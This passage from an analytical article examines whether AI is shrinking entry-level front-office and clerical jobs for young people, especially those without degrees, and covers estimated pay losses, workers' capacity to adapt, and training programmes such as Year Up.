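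Neither result is specific to front-office or clerical work, and the most exposed industries are mainly in software and information technology. The graduates' difficulties could still affect school-leavers, because a computing graduate who can't find a programming job may apply for a front-desk job. Employers would then have less reason to hire an applicant without a degree.

Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. Gioino cites a New York Fed estimate that 42 percent of recent graduates were in jobs that don't normally require a degree. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that this share has risen only slightly in three years and was higher as late as 2017, before ChatGPT was released.

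### Young people without degrees

Young people without degrees are more likely than graduates to want a first job at a front desk, but there is much less evidence about what they do when they can't get one. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, found that 11.8 percent of workers aged 22 to 27 without a four-year degree were in office and administrative support in the year to March 2026, compared with 9.9 percent of graduates the same age. Among the non-graduates, 26.8 percent worked in service jobs.

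The institute doubts that AI is behind young people's difficulties. Young graduates work in occupations that are, on average, much more exposed to AI than those of other young people. If AI were the cause, it should have hurt graduates more, but unemployment rose by about as much for both groups.

That argument is reasonable for young workers as a whole but weak for would-be clerks. If a fifth of the office jobs held by young non-graduates disappeared, 2.4 percent of the group's workers would be affected. If three-quarters of them found work in shops, warehouses or cafés, unemployment in the group would rise by only about 0.6 points, which a general slowdown could easily hide. Total employment in service occupations grew 6.2 percent between 2023 and 2026, so such jobs were probably available.

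The household survey by Dominski and colleagues found the clearest fall in exposed jobs among under-30s without a degree, but it didn't track what jobs those who missed out took next. A school-leaver who becomes a waiter instead of a receptionist may earn about the same at first. Any loss would come later, when the waiter doesn't get the customer service job that a receptionist would move into.

### How long a pay loss might last

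Gioino compares the 13 percent fall in graduates' earnings to the effect of graduating in a severe recession. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz, 2012) measures how long the effect of a recession lasted for Canadian men who left college between the 1970s and the 1990s. Graduating in a typical recession reduced their earnings by about 9 percent at first. The gap halved within five years and closed after about ten, largely because graduates moved to better-paying employers.

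A loss that starts at 13 percent and fades at the same rate adds up to about 65 percent of a year's pay:

5 × (13 + 6.5)/2 + 5 × (6.5 + 0)/2 ≈ 65.

For someone who would otherwise have earned $38,000 a year, roughly a receptionist's median pay, that is about $25,000 over ten years, ignoring raises and inflation.

This figure is probably too high for many would-be receptionists, whose alternatives pay nearly as well. Median pay for hotel desk clerks is only about 8 percent lower. Missing out on a job with little chance of promotion also means losing less future pay. In a recession most employers cut back at once, but in the past few years young people shut out of exposed jobs could still find work elsewhere.

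Other differences could make the loss last longer. People who graduate in a recession catch up when employers start hiring again, but jobs that AI has replaced may never return. Oreopoulos and his coauthors also found large differences around the average, with less advantaged graduates recovering more slowly and sometimes not at all. People without degrees may find it even harder to catch up if gateway occupations shrink at the same time as first jobs.

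### Who would find it hardest to move

If employers do start laying off clerks, many of those affected will have few savings and limited options. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates how easily workers in each occupation could change jobs. Its index combines savings that workers can spend quickly, how far their skills transfer to growing occupations, how densely populated their area is, and how many of them are 55 or older. The underlying paper, *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026), covers 356 occupations that employ 95.9 percent of the workforce.

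Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million are in occupations where workers have an above-average capacity to adapt, such as software development and law. Another 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt, and 86 percent of them are women.

Nearly all of these workers hold front-office or clerical jobs: 2.5 million are office clerks, 1.7 million are secretaries and administrative assistants, 965,000 are receptionists and information clerks, and 831,000 are medical secretaries. They make up a larger share of the workforce in small cities, especially college towns and state capitals, where a university or a government may be the main office employer.

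Age partly explains the low scores. Manning and colleagues cite research on the Great Recession that found that people aged 55 to 64 who lost a job were about 16 percentage points less likely to find another than those aged 35 to 44. The older telephone operators had similar trouble.

The index gives everyone in an occupation the same score, so it describes beginners poorly. A 22-year-old receptionist gets a low score partly because many of her colleagues are near retirement. Her youth is an advantage, but she may have almost no savings. The index also describes people who lose a job, but most of the young people affected so far were never hired.

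Manning and colleagues' assessment may be too optimistic if several office occupations shrink together. They based it mainly on evidence from local layoffs, after which a secretary could look for similar work at another company. That option helps much less if other companies are automating the same work.

### Rebuilding the first step

Some training programmes have raised young people's pay by providing an internship that serves as a first office job. Year Up, an American programme for people aged 18 to 24 without a college degree, offers about six months of classes followed by a six-month internship at a company. In a randomised trial that enrolled people in 2013 and 2014, those offered a place later earned roughly $7,000 a year more than the control group, and the gain lasted several years.

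The trial is good evidence that a structured start can change a career, but it took place before generative AI. The programme prepared people for jobs such as IT support and financial operations, which AI now affects. It also relies on companies having enough junior work for an intern, so it could become harder to run just as more people need it.

Removing degree requirements is cheaper, and more than 30 states have done it for some public jobs, according to Heck. Opportunity@Work's *Skilled Workers Are Finally Gaining Ground* (2026) credits deliberate changes in hiring with reopening good jobs to people without degrees. But an employer can drop the requirement from its advertisements and still choose graduates. A useful test would compare whom employers hired before and after the change, and what those people earned five years later.
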